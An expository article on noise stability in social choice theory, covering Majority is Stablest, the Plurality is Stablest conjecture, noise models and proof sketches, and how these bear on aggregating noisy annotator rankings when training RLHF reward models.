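# Majority is Stablest and the choice of aggregation rule for noisy preference rankings in reward modelling

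## How ranked human judgements become a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a possible response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that response to others. Developers fit the model to judgements from annotators, usually people but sometimes language models, who compare or rank responses. Some of those judgements are mistakes, and even careful annotators disagree, so developers have to derive a single order from conflicting judgements. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has dealt with this problem since the eighteenth century. One branch, the theory of noise stability, compares voting rules by how often their outcome stays the same after random errors in the votes. Its central theorem, Majority is Stablest, supports majority vote when there are two options. With three or more, the choice of rule is less settled, and there are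 serious arguments for several.

### From rankings to scores

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models towards goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Because the reward model replaces all the annotators in this last step, the way it resolves their disagreements affects the finished system.

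In the most common task, an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that developers usually keep only which response was preferred. Language models now supply many of these labels, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

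Ranking several responses at once is quicker than comparing them two at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses per prompt, and split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The comparisons from one ranking are not independent, because one person produced them in one sitting. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging over them worked better, and the averaging also stops longer rankings from dominating. The contractors who labelled the training data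 agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their disagreements include both errors and honest differences of opinion, which the agreement rate alone cannot separate.

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response y has a reward r(y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

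P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. The second form follows from the first on dividing top and bottom by exp(r(y₁)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Put differently, the difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair the loss is

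−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the optimiser lowers its average over the dataset. If the chosen response already leads by 2, the pair costs about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the pair costs about 2.13, so a label that contradicts a confident score pulls hard on it, whether or not the label is right. Only differences enter the formula. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and the InstructGPT team fixed the zero point by hand.

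Some developers fit whole rankings without splitting them into pairs. Lambert gives the example of Starling, an early open model whose reward model used the Plackett–Luce formula. The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why the fit is a voting rule

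The loss does not depend on who gave a label. If seven annotators prefer the first of two responses and three prefer the second, the loss averages over all ten comparisons. The best fit scores the first response higher by log(7/3), about 0.85, which reproduces the 70% preference exactly. The majority's choice therefore gets the higher reward, even though nobody explicitly chose a voting rule. With three or more responses, a single score per response generally cannot match the preference rates for every pair at once.

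*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formalises this connection by defining an aggregation rule as a function that takes a profile (the full collection of rankings or comparisons from all annotators) and returns a single ranking. Bradley–Terry fitting is an aggregation rule in this sense, whether or not developers intended to choose one, because it turns a set of comparisons into scores that rank the responses. This description is somewhat idealised because it lets each response's score move freely, whereas a real reward model uses the same weights to score every response.

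Other rules can give other answers from the same ballots. Suppose 19 annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, as follows.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 6 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 4 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts first places only. A has 7, B and C have 6 each, and A wins.

Borda count scores a response by how many others each annotator ranks below it. With three responses, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. C wins with 21 points, ahead of B with 20 and A with 16, because of its nine second places.

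A third approach is to take a majority vote on each pair. B beats A by 10 to 9 and C by 10 to 9, while C beats A by 12 to 7. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the response that wins every such contest, and A, which won the plurality vote, is the Condorcet loser, the response that loses every one. Copeland's rule ranks responses by the number of contests they win, which is two for B, one for C and none for A. Kemeny's rule returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise judgements. Here that is B, C, A, which contradicts 25 of the 57, while the next best, C, B, A, contradicts 26. Both are pairwise-majority rules, meaning that they return the ranking given by the head-to-head majorities whenever these contain no cycle.

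Majority preferences sometimes form a cycle. If one annotator ranks A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. Xiao and colleagues point out that no rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's and C's exceed A's.

The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to all 57 pairs from the 19 annotators, gives C a score of about 0.14, B 0.07 and A −0.21. This is also the Borda order, for a reason explained in the case for Borda count. The fitted scores imply that 52% of annotators would prefer C to B, but only 9 of the 19 (47%) did. A reward model can therefore score another response above one that beats every rival head to head. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford online textbook, describes the choice of aggregation method as a value judgement.

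### How random errors enter the ballots

Each of the three winners in that profile would change if one pair were swapped in one ballot. If a single annotator's ballot had been C, A, B instead of A, C, B, plurality would have chosen C. Swapping B and C in one of the A, B, C ballots would have made C the Condorcet winner, and the same swap in one of the C, B, A ballots would have made B the Borda winner. How often such errors change the winner depends on which errors are likely, and the literature uses three main models of them. All three start from clean labels, the ones annotators would have given without random corruption.

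The simplest noise model reverses single pairs. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes a voting machine that records the opposite of each vote with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Heilman (2020), in *Designing Stable Elections*, considers applying the same noise to every pair in a ranking of more than two responses. The result may not be a ranking. If only the pair A–C is reversed in the ballot A, B, C, the recorded preferences are A over B, B over C and C over A. Borda count and Copeland's rule can still use these pairs, but plurality can't, because no response is ranked first.

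A second model replaces whole ballots, as if an annotator occasionally clicked without reading. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022), each ballot stays the same with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise replaced by a ranking drawn uniformly from all possible rankings. The replacement can match the original by chance. Three responses have six possible rankings, so the ballot changes with probability 5ε/6.

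Mallows noise, the third model, makes small errors more likely than large ones. The probability of recording a given ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs on which it differs from the clean ranking and φ is a number between 0 and 1. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, by Kahng, Lee and colleagues, uses this model for errors in machine predictions of how the stakeholders of a food-donation service would rank possible recipients. The paper also describes an equivalent procedure, which applies pair reversal, keeping each pair with probability 1/(1 + φ) and reversing it otherwise, and starts again if the result contains a cycle.

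Mallows noise and random replacement of whole ballots produce very different errors. With three responses and φ = 0.1, Mallows noise leaves 82% of ballots intact and completely reverses fewer than one in a thousand. If random replacement also leaves 82% intact, each of the five wrong rankings, including the complete reversal, has a probability of 3.6%. Mallows noise reverses the order of an annotator's first and second choices 9% of the time and of the first and third under 2%, while random replacement reverses every pair with the same probability.

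Authors measure the amount of noise in different units, which causes a good deal of confusion. For a choice between two responses, write each vote as +1 or −1. The corruption probability ε is the chance that a uniformly random vote replaces the clean one. Half of these replacements agree with the original, so the flip rate δ, the chance that the label actually changes, is ε/2. The product of the clean and the corrupted vote is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, and its average is (1 − δ) − δ. That average is the correlation ρ. Hence

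ρ = 1 − ε = 1 − 2δ, and δ = ε/2 = (1 − ρ)/2.

With ε = 0.10, about 100 of every 1,000 labels are redrawn at random and about 50 of them change, so δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.90. The voting machine that records 1% of votes as their opposite has δ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.98. Reading "10% corruption" as 10% of labels reversed therefore doubles the noise. Papers also use the letters differently. Heilman, in a calculation about the US electoral college, writes ρ = 1 − 2ε, where ε is the quantity called δ here. For longer rankings under whole-ballot replacement, δ = ε/2 still holds for any one pair, because a random ranking puts either response ahead half the time. Mallows noise has no single δ, as the 9% and 2% above show.

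### Keeping the vote and finding the truth

A rule can be robust to noise in two senses. In the first, it returns the same outcome on the corrupted labels as it would have on the clean ones, whether or not the clean labels reflected good judgement. Noise stability measures this agreement, averaged over random votes. Kahng and colleagues have the same aim. They assume that each voter has their own true ranking, and that a good rule gives the result those true rankings would have given.

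The other reading is that there is one correct ranking, each annotator reports it with some error, and a good aggregation rule recovers it. This is the classic use of the Mallows model. The Bradley–Terry model fits this reading more naturally than the first, since it gives each response one reward and treats disagreement as random variation around it.

A rule can be perfectly stable and still choose the wrong winner. Heilman notes that a rule which elects the loser of every majority vote preserves its outcome exactly as often as majority vote does. For a less contrived example, suppose that A in the profile above is the only accurate response, and that the 12 annotators who put C above A did so because C had neater formatting, a habit that Lambert lists among the known biases of preference data. A rule that protects C's lead over A from stray errors would then preserve the annotators' mistake,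 because stability doesn't correct an error that most of the clean labels share.

The rival answers differ partly because they assume different models of noise and have different aims. For two responses, Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved that majority vote is essentially the most stable of the rules that give both responses an equal chance of winning under random votes and give no annotator much influence. The corresponding conjecture for three or more responses is that plurality is the most stable. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) proves this for three responses at correlations between −1/2 and 2/5, but the conjecture's geometric counterpart remains open for four or more, according to *On the Propeller Conjecture* (2026). Heilman conjectures that Borda count is the most stable of the rules that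 never elect a Condorcet loser, and Kahng and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for it under Mallows noise. Defenders of pairwise majorities would follow Copeland or Kemeny, and Xiao and colleagues show that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting makes the reward model follow Copeland's rule. The remaining option is to estimate how often annotators err and use that estimate when fitting the reward model, instead of relying on a fixed voting rule.

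## The case for majority vote between two responses

With only two responses to compare, plurality, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all reduce to majority vote, because the response with more first places also has the higher Borda count and wins the only head-to-head contest. A developer could still use a different rule, such as letting the most experienced annotator decide, or having each labelling team choose a response and then taking a majority of the teams. Majority is Stablest covers all such rules, including many impractical ones.

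### The theorem

Each of n annotators compares two responses, and xᵢ is +1 if annotator i prefers the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. An aggregation rule is a function f that maps the list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to +1 or −1. Majority vote returns the sign of the sum x₁ + … + xₙ, with n odd so that there are no ties.

The theorem assumes that the clean labels X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and that each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, as if every annotator tossed a fair coin. The corrupted label Yᵢ equals Xᵢ with probability ρ and is otherwise a fresh coin toss, again independently for each annotator. The noise stability of a rule is the average product of its two outcomes:

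S_ρ(f) = E[f(X) f(Y)].

The product is +1 when the corruption leaves the outcome unchanged and −1 when it changes the outcome. The outcome therefore changes with probability ½(1 − S_ρ(f)). At a stability of 1 it never changes, and at a stability of 0 it changes half the time.

The influence of annotator i is the probability that reversing their vote, and no other, reverses the outcome:

Infᵢ(f) = P[f(X₁, …, Xᵢ, …, Xₙ) ≠ f(X₁, …, −Xᵢ, …, Xₙ)].

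Under majority vote, one annotator's vote changes the result only when the others split evenly. Heilman gives each vote's influence as about √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of annotators. This is 0.16 for 25 annotators and 0.08 for 101.

A balanced rule is one with E[f(X)] = 0, so that each response wins half the time. Any rule that treats the two responses alike is balanced, because reversing every vote then reverses the winner. Mossel and colleagues proved the following. For any correlation ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any tolerance η > 0, there is a threshold τ > 0 such that every balanced rule with Infᵢ(f) ≤ τ for all i satisfies

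S_ρ(f) ≤ (2/π) arcsin ρ + η.

The first term on the right is the limit of majority vote's stability as the number of annotators grows. The threshold depends on ρ and η, but not on the rule or n.

Without the balance condition, the most stable rule would be to ignore the votes and always choose the first response, which has a stability of 1.

A more general form of the theorem covers votes that all lean the same way and rules that aren't balanced. Suppose each annotator independently favours the first response with probability 0.6. A simple majority of a large panel will then nearly always choose that response, so it is very stable but far from balanced. Mossel and colleagues show that, for any given chance of the first response winning, the most stable low-influence rule is essentially a threshold on the number of votes. To give both responses an equal chance in this example, the rule would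 have to require about 60% of the votes for the first response to win.

The tolerance η deserves some attention, because it limits what the theorem can say about a real panel. Mossel and colleagues bound it by a constant times

[1/(1 − ρ)] × log log(1/τ) / log(1/τ),

which shrinks extremely slowly. In a majority vote among 100 million annotators, each has an influence of about 0.00008, and the ratio of logarithms is still about 0.24. At ε = 0.1 the factor 1/(1 − ρ) multiplies this by 10. Since no stability can exceed 1, a bound of that size excludes nothing unless the unstated constant is very small. The theorem is really a statement about the limit of many annotators with little influence each, and it doesn't establish how close majority comes to the best possible rule for a panel of 25.

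### Where the arcsine comes from

The stability of majority vote follows from the central limit theorem. Let A be the sum of the clean votes divided by √n, and let B be the same quantity for the corrupted votes. For large n, A and B are approximately standard normal. Each product XᵢYᵢ has mean ρ and the annotators are independent, so A and B have correlation ρ. Corruption changes the outcome exactly when A and B have opposite signs.

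To find how often that happens, draw two arrows of length 1 from the origin of a plane, with an angle θ between them such that cos θ = ρ. Then pick a random point g whose two coordinates are independent standard normals. The projections of g onto the two arrows are standard normal variables with correlation cos θ, so they can stand in for A and B. Their signs differ when the line through the origin at right angles to g passes between the two arrows. Every direction of that line is equally likely, and a fraction θ/π of the directions fall between the arrows. Hence

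P(the majority outcome changes) = arccos(ρ)/π.

The stability is 1 minus twice this probability, which is 1 − (2/π) arccos ρ. Because arcsin ρ = π/2 − arccos ρ, that equals (2/π) arcsin ρ, the first term in the theorem.

| Corruption probability ε | Flip rate δ (one label changes) | Majority outcome changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 0.45% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 14% |
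| 0.2 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% |

If one label in 200 is wrong, the outcome of a majority vote among a very large panel still changes in about one comparison in 22. When ε is small, arccos(1 − ε) is close to √(2ε), so the chance of a change is about √(2ε)/π, or (2/π)√δ. Because this chance grows with the square root of the error rate, a hundredfold cut in ε, from 0.01 to 0.0001, makes changed outcomes only ten times rarer.

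A few wrong labels can change the winner because coin-toss votes are usually close. Among about 10,000 annotators, the winner typically leads by something like 100 votes. At δ = 0.005, about 50 labels flip. Each flip moves the lead by two votes, but some flips help the leader and others hurt, so together they typically move it by about 2√50, or 14 votes. The lead is smaller than 14 in about 11% of cases, and the errors work against the leader in about half of those. The winner therefore changes in roughly 5 or 6% of cases, not far from the exact 4.5%.

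Under these assumptions, adding annotators doesn't make the outcome any safer from noise. The typical lead grows like √n and the typical disturbance like √(δn), so the ratio of disturbance to lead is √δ (up to a constant) for a panel of any size. More annotators would help if most of them preferred the same response, since the lead would then grow in proportion to n.

Mossel and colleagues show that when influences are small enough relative to ε, every balanced rule has a stability of at most about 1 − (√8/π)√ε. The outcome therefore changes with probability at least about 0.45√ε, and majority attains this constant. Jean Bourgain had proved in 2001 that this probability must grow at a rate close to √ε, but he did not obtain the constant.

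### Why a single annotator would beat the majority

Suppose the rule is to follow annotator 1, so that f(x) = x₁. Social choice theorists call this a dictator rule. Its outcome changes only when that annotator's label changes, which happens with probability δ, and its stability is ρ. At ε = 0.1, the dictator's outcome changes 5% of the time and the majority's changes 14% of the time.

In fact, no balanced rule of any kind is more stable than a dictator. The argument takes a few lines and uses an expansion that the main proof also needs. Any rule on ±1 votes can be written as a sum of products of votes:

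f(x) = Σ_T c_T · (product of xᵢ over all i in T),

where T runs over all sets of annotators and each c_T is a fixed number. For three annotators, majority vote is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), as one can check by putting in the eight possible lists of votes. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, because f² = 1.

Now multiply f(X) by f(Y) and take the average. Terms belonging to different sets cancel out. A product of k clean votes has correlation ρᵏ with the same product of corrupted votes, because each vote contributes a factor ρ. This gives

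S_ρ(f) = Σ_T ρ^|T| c_T²,

where |T| is the number of annotators in T. A balanced rule has no constant term, so every square in the sum carries a factor of ρ or less, and the total can't exceed ρ. A dictator reaches ρ because its only term is a single vote. Rules that depend on combinations of votes lose more, and the larger the combinations, the more they lose.

The same coefficients give the influence of annotator i, the sum of c_T² over the sets T that contain i. A dictator has an influence of 1. *Majority is Stablest* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2012) starts by comparing a dictator, which is the most stable balanced rule, with majority, which is essentially the most stable once no annotator has much influence.

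If developers collect one label per comparison, whoever supplies the label is a dictator for that comparison, even if thousands of annotators share the work and none has much power over the dataset. That arrangement is more noise-stable than asking a hundred people and taking a majority, so the theorem doesn't support collecting more labels per comparison. It applies once many people have already labelled the same pair and a developer has to combine their answers. Developers have other reasons to ask many people, since one person may have unusual tastes or be wrong, and noise stability measures neither. Mossel and colleagues themselves justify the influence condition for elections by arguing that no voter should have undue power.

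### How the proof works

Mossel and colleagues prove the theorem by replacing each vote of +1 or −1 with a normally distributed number. Christer Borell had solved the corresponding problem for such votes in 1985.

The expansion writes a rule as a polynomial, a sum of products that can take any numbers as inputs. One can therefore replace every coin toss xᵢ with an independent standard normal variable gᵢ and keep the coefficients. The stability stays exactly the same because its formula contains only the coefficients and ρ. However, the polynomial, which always returns +1 or −1 on ordinary votes, can return any real number on normal inputs.

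The invariance principle, the main new tool in the paper, controls how much the outputs change. It states that if every influence is small and the polynomial multiplies together at most d votes at a time, its outputs have nearly the same distribution under coin tosses as under normal inputs. The proof replaces one vote at a time, as in a classical proof of the central limit theorem. A fair ±1 vote and a standard normal variable both have mean 0, variance 1 and a third moment of 0. If one measures the outputs with any smooth function, the first difference that a single replacement can make comes from the fourth-order term in its Taylor expansion, and that term is at most a multiple of Infᵢ(f)². Adding up the replacements gives

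Σ Infᵢ² ≤ τ · Σ Infᵢ ≤ τd,

because each squared coefficient counts towards at most d influences. The total error comes to at most 10ᵈτ, times a constant for the smooth function. A dictator shows why small influences are necessary here. Its polynomial is just x₁, and replacing that one vote turns two possible outputs into a whole bell curve.

The factor 10ᵈ is a problem because majority vote among n annotators includes a product of all n votes. The solution is to add a little noise first, by multiplying each coefficient by (1 − γ)ᵏ, where k is the number of votes in its product and γ is small. The long products then almost disappear. If ρ = ρ′(1 − γ)², so that ρ′ is slightly larger than ρ, the smoothed polynomial has the same stability at ρ′ as the original rule had at ρ.

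When the inputs are ordinary votes, the smoothed polynomial is an average of +1s and −1s, so it lies between −1 and 1. By the invariance principle, it also stays almost entirely within that range when its inputs are normal variables. Cutting off the values outside the range introduces an error of a small power of τ. The resulting function has values between −1 and 1 and an average close to 0, so Borell's result applies to it.

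Mossel and Neeman (2018) state Borell's inequality in *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability*. Let X and Y now be lists of standard normal variables in which matching entries have a positive correlation ρ and all others are independent. A half-space is the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. For any sets A₁ and A₂, the probability that X lies in A₁ and Y in A₂ is at most the corresponding probability for two parallel half-spaces with the same individual probabilities as A₁ and A₂. Heilman compares the result to a soap bubble, which takes the shape with the least surface for the air it holds. Noise moves a point a short distance, and the outcome changes if the point crosses the boundary between the two winning regions. When the probabilities of those regions are fixed, a crossing is least likely under the normal distribution if the boundary is flat.

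The set where g₁ + … + gₙ is positive is a half-space with probability ½, and it corresponds to majority vote with normal variables in place of votes. Its stability is (2/π) arcsin ρ, by the earlier calculation with two arrows. By Borell's inequality, this is the highest stability that a balanced function of normal variables can have. A convexity argument extends the bound to functions with values between −1 and 1.

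The argument so far bounds S_ρ(f) by (2/π) arcsin ρ′ plus a power of τ whose exponent is proportional to γ. The last step is to return to the original votes by replacing ρ′ with ρ, which adds an error proportional to γ/(1 − ρ). A smaller γ reduces this error but makes the power of τ larger. The best compromise is a γ of about log log(1/τ)/log(1/τ), which is why the error in the theorem shrinks slowly.

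De and colleagues later proved the result by induction on the number of votes, without using the invariance principle or Borell's inequality. The result therefore doesn't depend on replacing the votes with normal variables.

### Which other rules come close

Majority is Stablest is more useful for choosing a rule because low-influence rules that differ greatly from every weighted majority are noticeably less stable. This follows from work by Mossel and Neeman, who show that half-spaces are the only sets that reach Borell's bound, apart from changes of probability zero, and that any set that nearly reaches it is nearly a half-space. For voting, this means that a low-influence rule whose stability is within η of the maximum agrees with some weighted majority on nearly all profiles, and the share on which they differ is at most a constant times a power of η. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026),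 in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, prove a sharper version for negative correlations, where the difference shrinks roughly like √η.

A weighted majority can be as stable as one person, one vote. Suppose that half the annotators have two votes each. As long as the panel is large and no single weight dominates, the central limit theorem applies to the weighted sums just as it did to the plain ones. The clean and corrupted sums still have correlation ρ, so in the limit the outcome still changes with probability arccos(ρ)/π. A developer who gives more weight to reliable annotators therefore loses no stability in the limit, but needs some other reason to do so.

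Voting in tiers is less stable than voting directly. Heilman considers a simplified version of the US electoral college, in which 51 equal groups each take a majority vote and the majority of groups then decides. When errors are very rare, the outcome changes about 5.7 times as often as in a direct vote. The ratio is smaller at higher error rates but still large. At ε = 0.01, if the groups are big, the two-tier outcome changes about 13% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a single group's choice or for one majority vote over everyone. The two-tier rule is balanced and gives no voter much influence, so the theorem applies to it. It does worse because a group that splits 501 to 500 counts as much as one that splits 900 to 101, and a close split is easy to reverse.

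### An adversary instead of random errors

Bad labels may also come from someone who wants a particular result and sees all the votes before choosing which ones to change. Majority vote is the best balanced rule against this threat too, and here the result is exact. For any odd number of annotators n and any number of changes k, majority has the fewest profiles on which an adversary who can change k votes can alter the outcome. Heilman gives a proof, which he credits to Daniel Kane.

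The proof uses Harper's inequality. Among all sets containing half of the possible profiles, the set in which one response has more than half the votes grows the least when every profile within k changes of it is added. This is the set of profiles where that response wins under majority vote, so any other balanced rule has at least as many profiles within k changes of the opposite outcome.

This result needs no condition on influence, because a dictator is now the worst choice instead of the best. The adversary can always change the outcome by changing the dictator's vote. The result also has no error term, so it holds for a panel of 25 as well as for an electorate of millions. But it counts every profile equally, which is the same coin-toss assumption as before.

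Majority vote is the best rule, but it isn't a strong defence. With 101 annotators, an adversary who can change one vote can alter the outcome on 16% of profiles, and one who can change five can alter it on 68%. Random errors at δ = 0.05 also reverse about five of the 101 votes, but they change the outcome only about 14% of the time. Errors that happen to favour the same response would change it at a rate somewhere in between.

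Majority vote has another advantage that doesn't depend on any model of noise. For every set of votes, it chooses the response that more annotators prefer, so no rule can satisfy more of them. Heilman traces this argument to Rousseau's *Du contrat social* (1762).

### The origin in computer science

Majority is Stablest began as a conjecture in work on MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. In the 2000s, Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that no efficient algorithm could guarantee more if Majority is Stablest, the Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP were all true. Buhai and colleagues give the 87.8% as the smallest ratio of arccos(ρ)/π, the probability that the outcome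 changes under majority vote, to (1 − ρ)/2, the probability that it changes under a dictator. The ratio is smallest at a negative correlation, ρ ≈ −0.69.

The second assumption is no longer needed. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. *On the Propeller Conjecture* has since dropped the assumption from a related hardness result.

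### What this recommends for two-way comparisons

If many annotators have compared the same two responses and their errors are independent, the theorem supports a single majority vote over all of them. The votes can be weighted, provided no one's weight dominates. Holding separate votes within teams, languages or batches would make the result more fragile, as would any other rule that differs from a weighted majority on a sizeable share of profiles.

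For an isolated pair, the usual reward-model training already follows majority vote, because the Bradley–Terry fit gives the majority's choice the higher score. The theorem supports that order but not any particular gap between the scores, because it concerns only which response wins. The guarantee does not extend to responses that appear in several pairs, or to a model that has to generalise across prompts, because the fit can then go against the majority on a pair.

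The assumption that needs the most care is that the clean votes are independent, fair coin tosses. Developers can make each label equally likely to favour the first or second response by shuffling the order in which the two appear. But shuffling doesn't make the annotators' votes independent, because a clearly better response attracts most of the votes wherever it appears. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from independent, fair coin tosses.

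The theorem therefore matters most for hard comparisons, where a large panel splits almost evenly. The choice of rule then affects how often random errors change the label, and no low-influence rule does better than majority. On easy comparisons, the lead is so large that a few random errors rarely matter, and a two-tier vote or a moderately different threshold would usually give the same answer as majority.

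## The case for plurality among three or more responses

Plurality, which counts only first places, is the simplest extension of majority vote. Choosing a favourite takes less work than ranking every response, and the developer doesn't have to decide how much a second place is worth. The mathematical argument for plurality comes from the same work on MAX-CUT as Majority is Stablest. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell asked whether plurality is also the most stable rule with more than two options, but nobody has yet proved this for most realistic amounts of noise.

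### The conjecture and its geometric form

Suppose that each of n annotators votes for one of K responses, independently and with equal probability. Each vote is kept with probability ρ and otherwise replaced by a uniformly random choice from all K. With three responses, a replacement matches the original vote with probability 1/3, so a vote changes with probability 2ε/3, where ε = 1 − ρ. Votes are no longer +1 or −1, so noise stability here means the probability that the clean and corrupted votes produce the same winner.

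Isaksson and Mossel (2009), in *Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications*, state the Plurality is Stablest conjecture in the same form as the theorem for two responses. A rule is now balanced if it gives each of the K responses a 1/K chance of winning. They conjecture that, at any correlation from 0 to 1, no balanced rule is noticeably more stable than plurality if every annotator's influence is small enough. Plurality's stability again means the limit it approaches as the number of annotators grows.

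For three responses, this limit can be pictured in a plane. Each response is represented by an arrow from the origin, and the three arrows have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. Adding the arrows for all n votes and dividing by √n gives a point that, for large n, approximately follows a two-dimensional normal distribution. The plurality winner is the response whose arrow is closest in direction to this point, so the plane splits into three 120-degree sectors, one for each winner. The corrupted votes give a second point, whose coordinates have correlation ρ with those of the first, and the winner changes when the two points fall in different sectors.

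The geometric counterpart, the Standard Simplex Conjecture, holds that these sectors are the most likely to keep such a pair of points together, among all divisions of a space into three regions of equal probability under the normal distribution. In a space of more than two dimensions, the sectors extend straight along the extra dimensions. For four responses, the regions are four cones in three-dimensional space, each centred on the direction of one corner of a regular tetrahedron. Isaksson and Mossel used an extended invariance principle to prove that the geometric and voting conjectures are equivalent.

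The probability that both points fall in the same 120-degree sector is

3[1/9 + (arccos²(−ρ) − arccos²(ρ/2)) / (4π²)].

At ρ = 0 the two arccosines are equal and the formula gives 1/3, as it should for unrelated votes. At ρ = 1 it gives 1. At ρ = 0.9 it gives 0.79, so the winner changes about 21% of the time.

| Corruption probability ε | Correlation ρ | One annotator's choice changes | Plurality winner changes | Conjecture proved for three responses? |
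|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.7% | 6.7% | No |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.3% | 15% | No |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.7% | 21% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 47% | No |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 51% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | Yes |

When errors are rare, plurality among three responses changes its winner about one and a half times as often as majority vote between two. A small disturbance can change the winner only near a boundary between outcomes. Majority vote divides the plane along a line through the origin, which is two half-lines, while plurality divides it into three sectors separated by three half-lines.

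### Why the proof for two responses does not carry over

The proof of Majority is Stablest relies on Borell's inequality, which shows that a flat boundary is best for two regions of any size. *Standard Simplices and Pluralities are Not the Most Noise Stable* (Heilman, Mossel and Neeman, 2014) proves that the natural candidate for three regions of unequal size, the same sectors with their meeting point moved away from the origin, is not best for any such sizes at any correlation other than zero.

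Their argument starts with a condition that any best division must meet. When a point on the boundary between regions 1 and 2 is corrupted, the chance that it lands in region 1 minus the chance that it lands in region 2 must be the same all along the boundary. If this difference were higher at one place than at another, giving region 1 a little extra ground at the first place and region 2 an equal amount at the second would make the division more stable without changing the regions' sizes.

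Corruption scales a point towards the origin by a factor of ρ and then adds a random displacement. A boundary passes the test if the difference between a point's chances of landing on each side is the same all along the boundary. A flat boundary between two regions passes wherever it lies, because the scaling moves every boundary point the same distance off the line. Three sectors that meet at the origin also pass, because the scaling moves each boundary point along its own boundary, and the random displacement is then equally likely to take it to either side.

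Once the meeting point has moved, the pull shifts the points of at least one boundary, say the one between regions 1 and 2, to one side. Far out along that boundary, where region 3 is too distant to matter, the difference approaches a nonzero value. Because the difference is an analytic function, if it were constant along the boundary, it would keep that nonzero value along the whole straight line containing the boundary. But past the meeting point, that line runs into the middle of region 3, where the chances of landing in region 1 or region 2 both fall towards zero, so the difference does too. The difference therefore can't be constant along the boundary, and some other division is more stable.

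This rules out a class of proofs but does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only the case where every response has an equal chance of winning. Heilman and colleagues point out that the known proofs of Borell's inequality all depend on the half-space being the most noise-stable set at every size. A proof for three responses must instead use the fact that the regions are equal in size.

### What is proved for three responses

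Heilman and Tarter (2021), in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations*, gave the first proof at any fixed level of noise. Their main result is that a best division into K regions varies in at most K − 1 directions, however many dimensions the space has. They calculate that sliding a best division a tiny distance, in a direction that keeps each region's probability fixed, raises the stability by an amount proportional to 1/ρ − 1 unless the slide leaves the division unchanged. Nothing can improve a best division, so every such slide must leave it unchanged. Keeping the K probabilities fixed places only K − 1 conditions on the direction of the slide, so the division can vary in at most K − 1 directions.

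The problem for three responses therefore reduces to one in the plane, which Heilman had already solved for extremely small correlations. The proof is known to cover a correlation of e^(−20 × 3^(10¹⁴)), at which practically every ballot is random.

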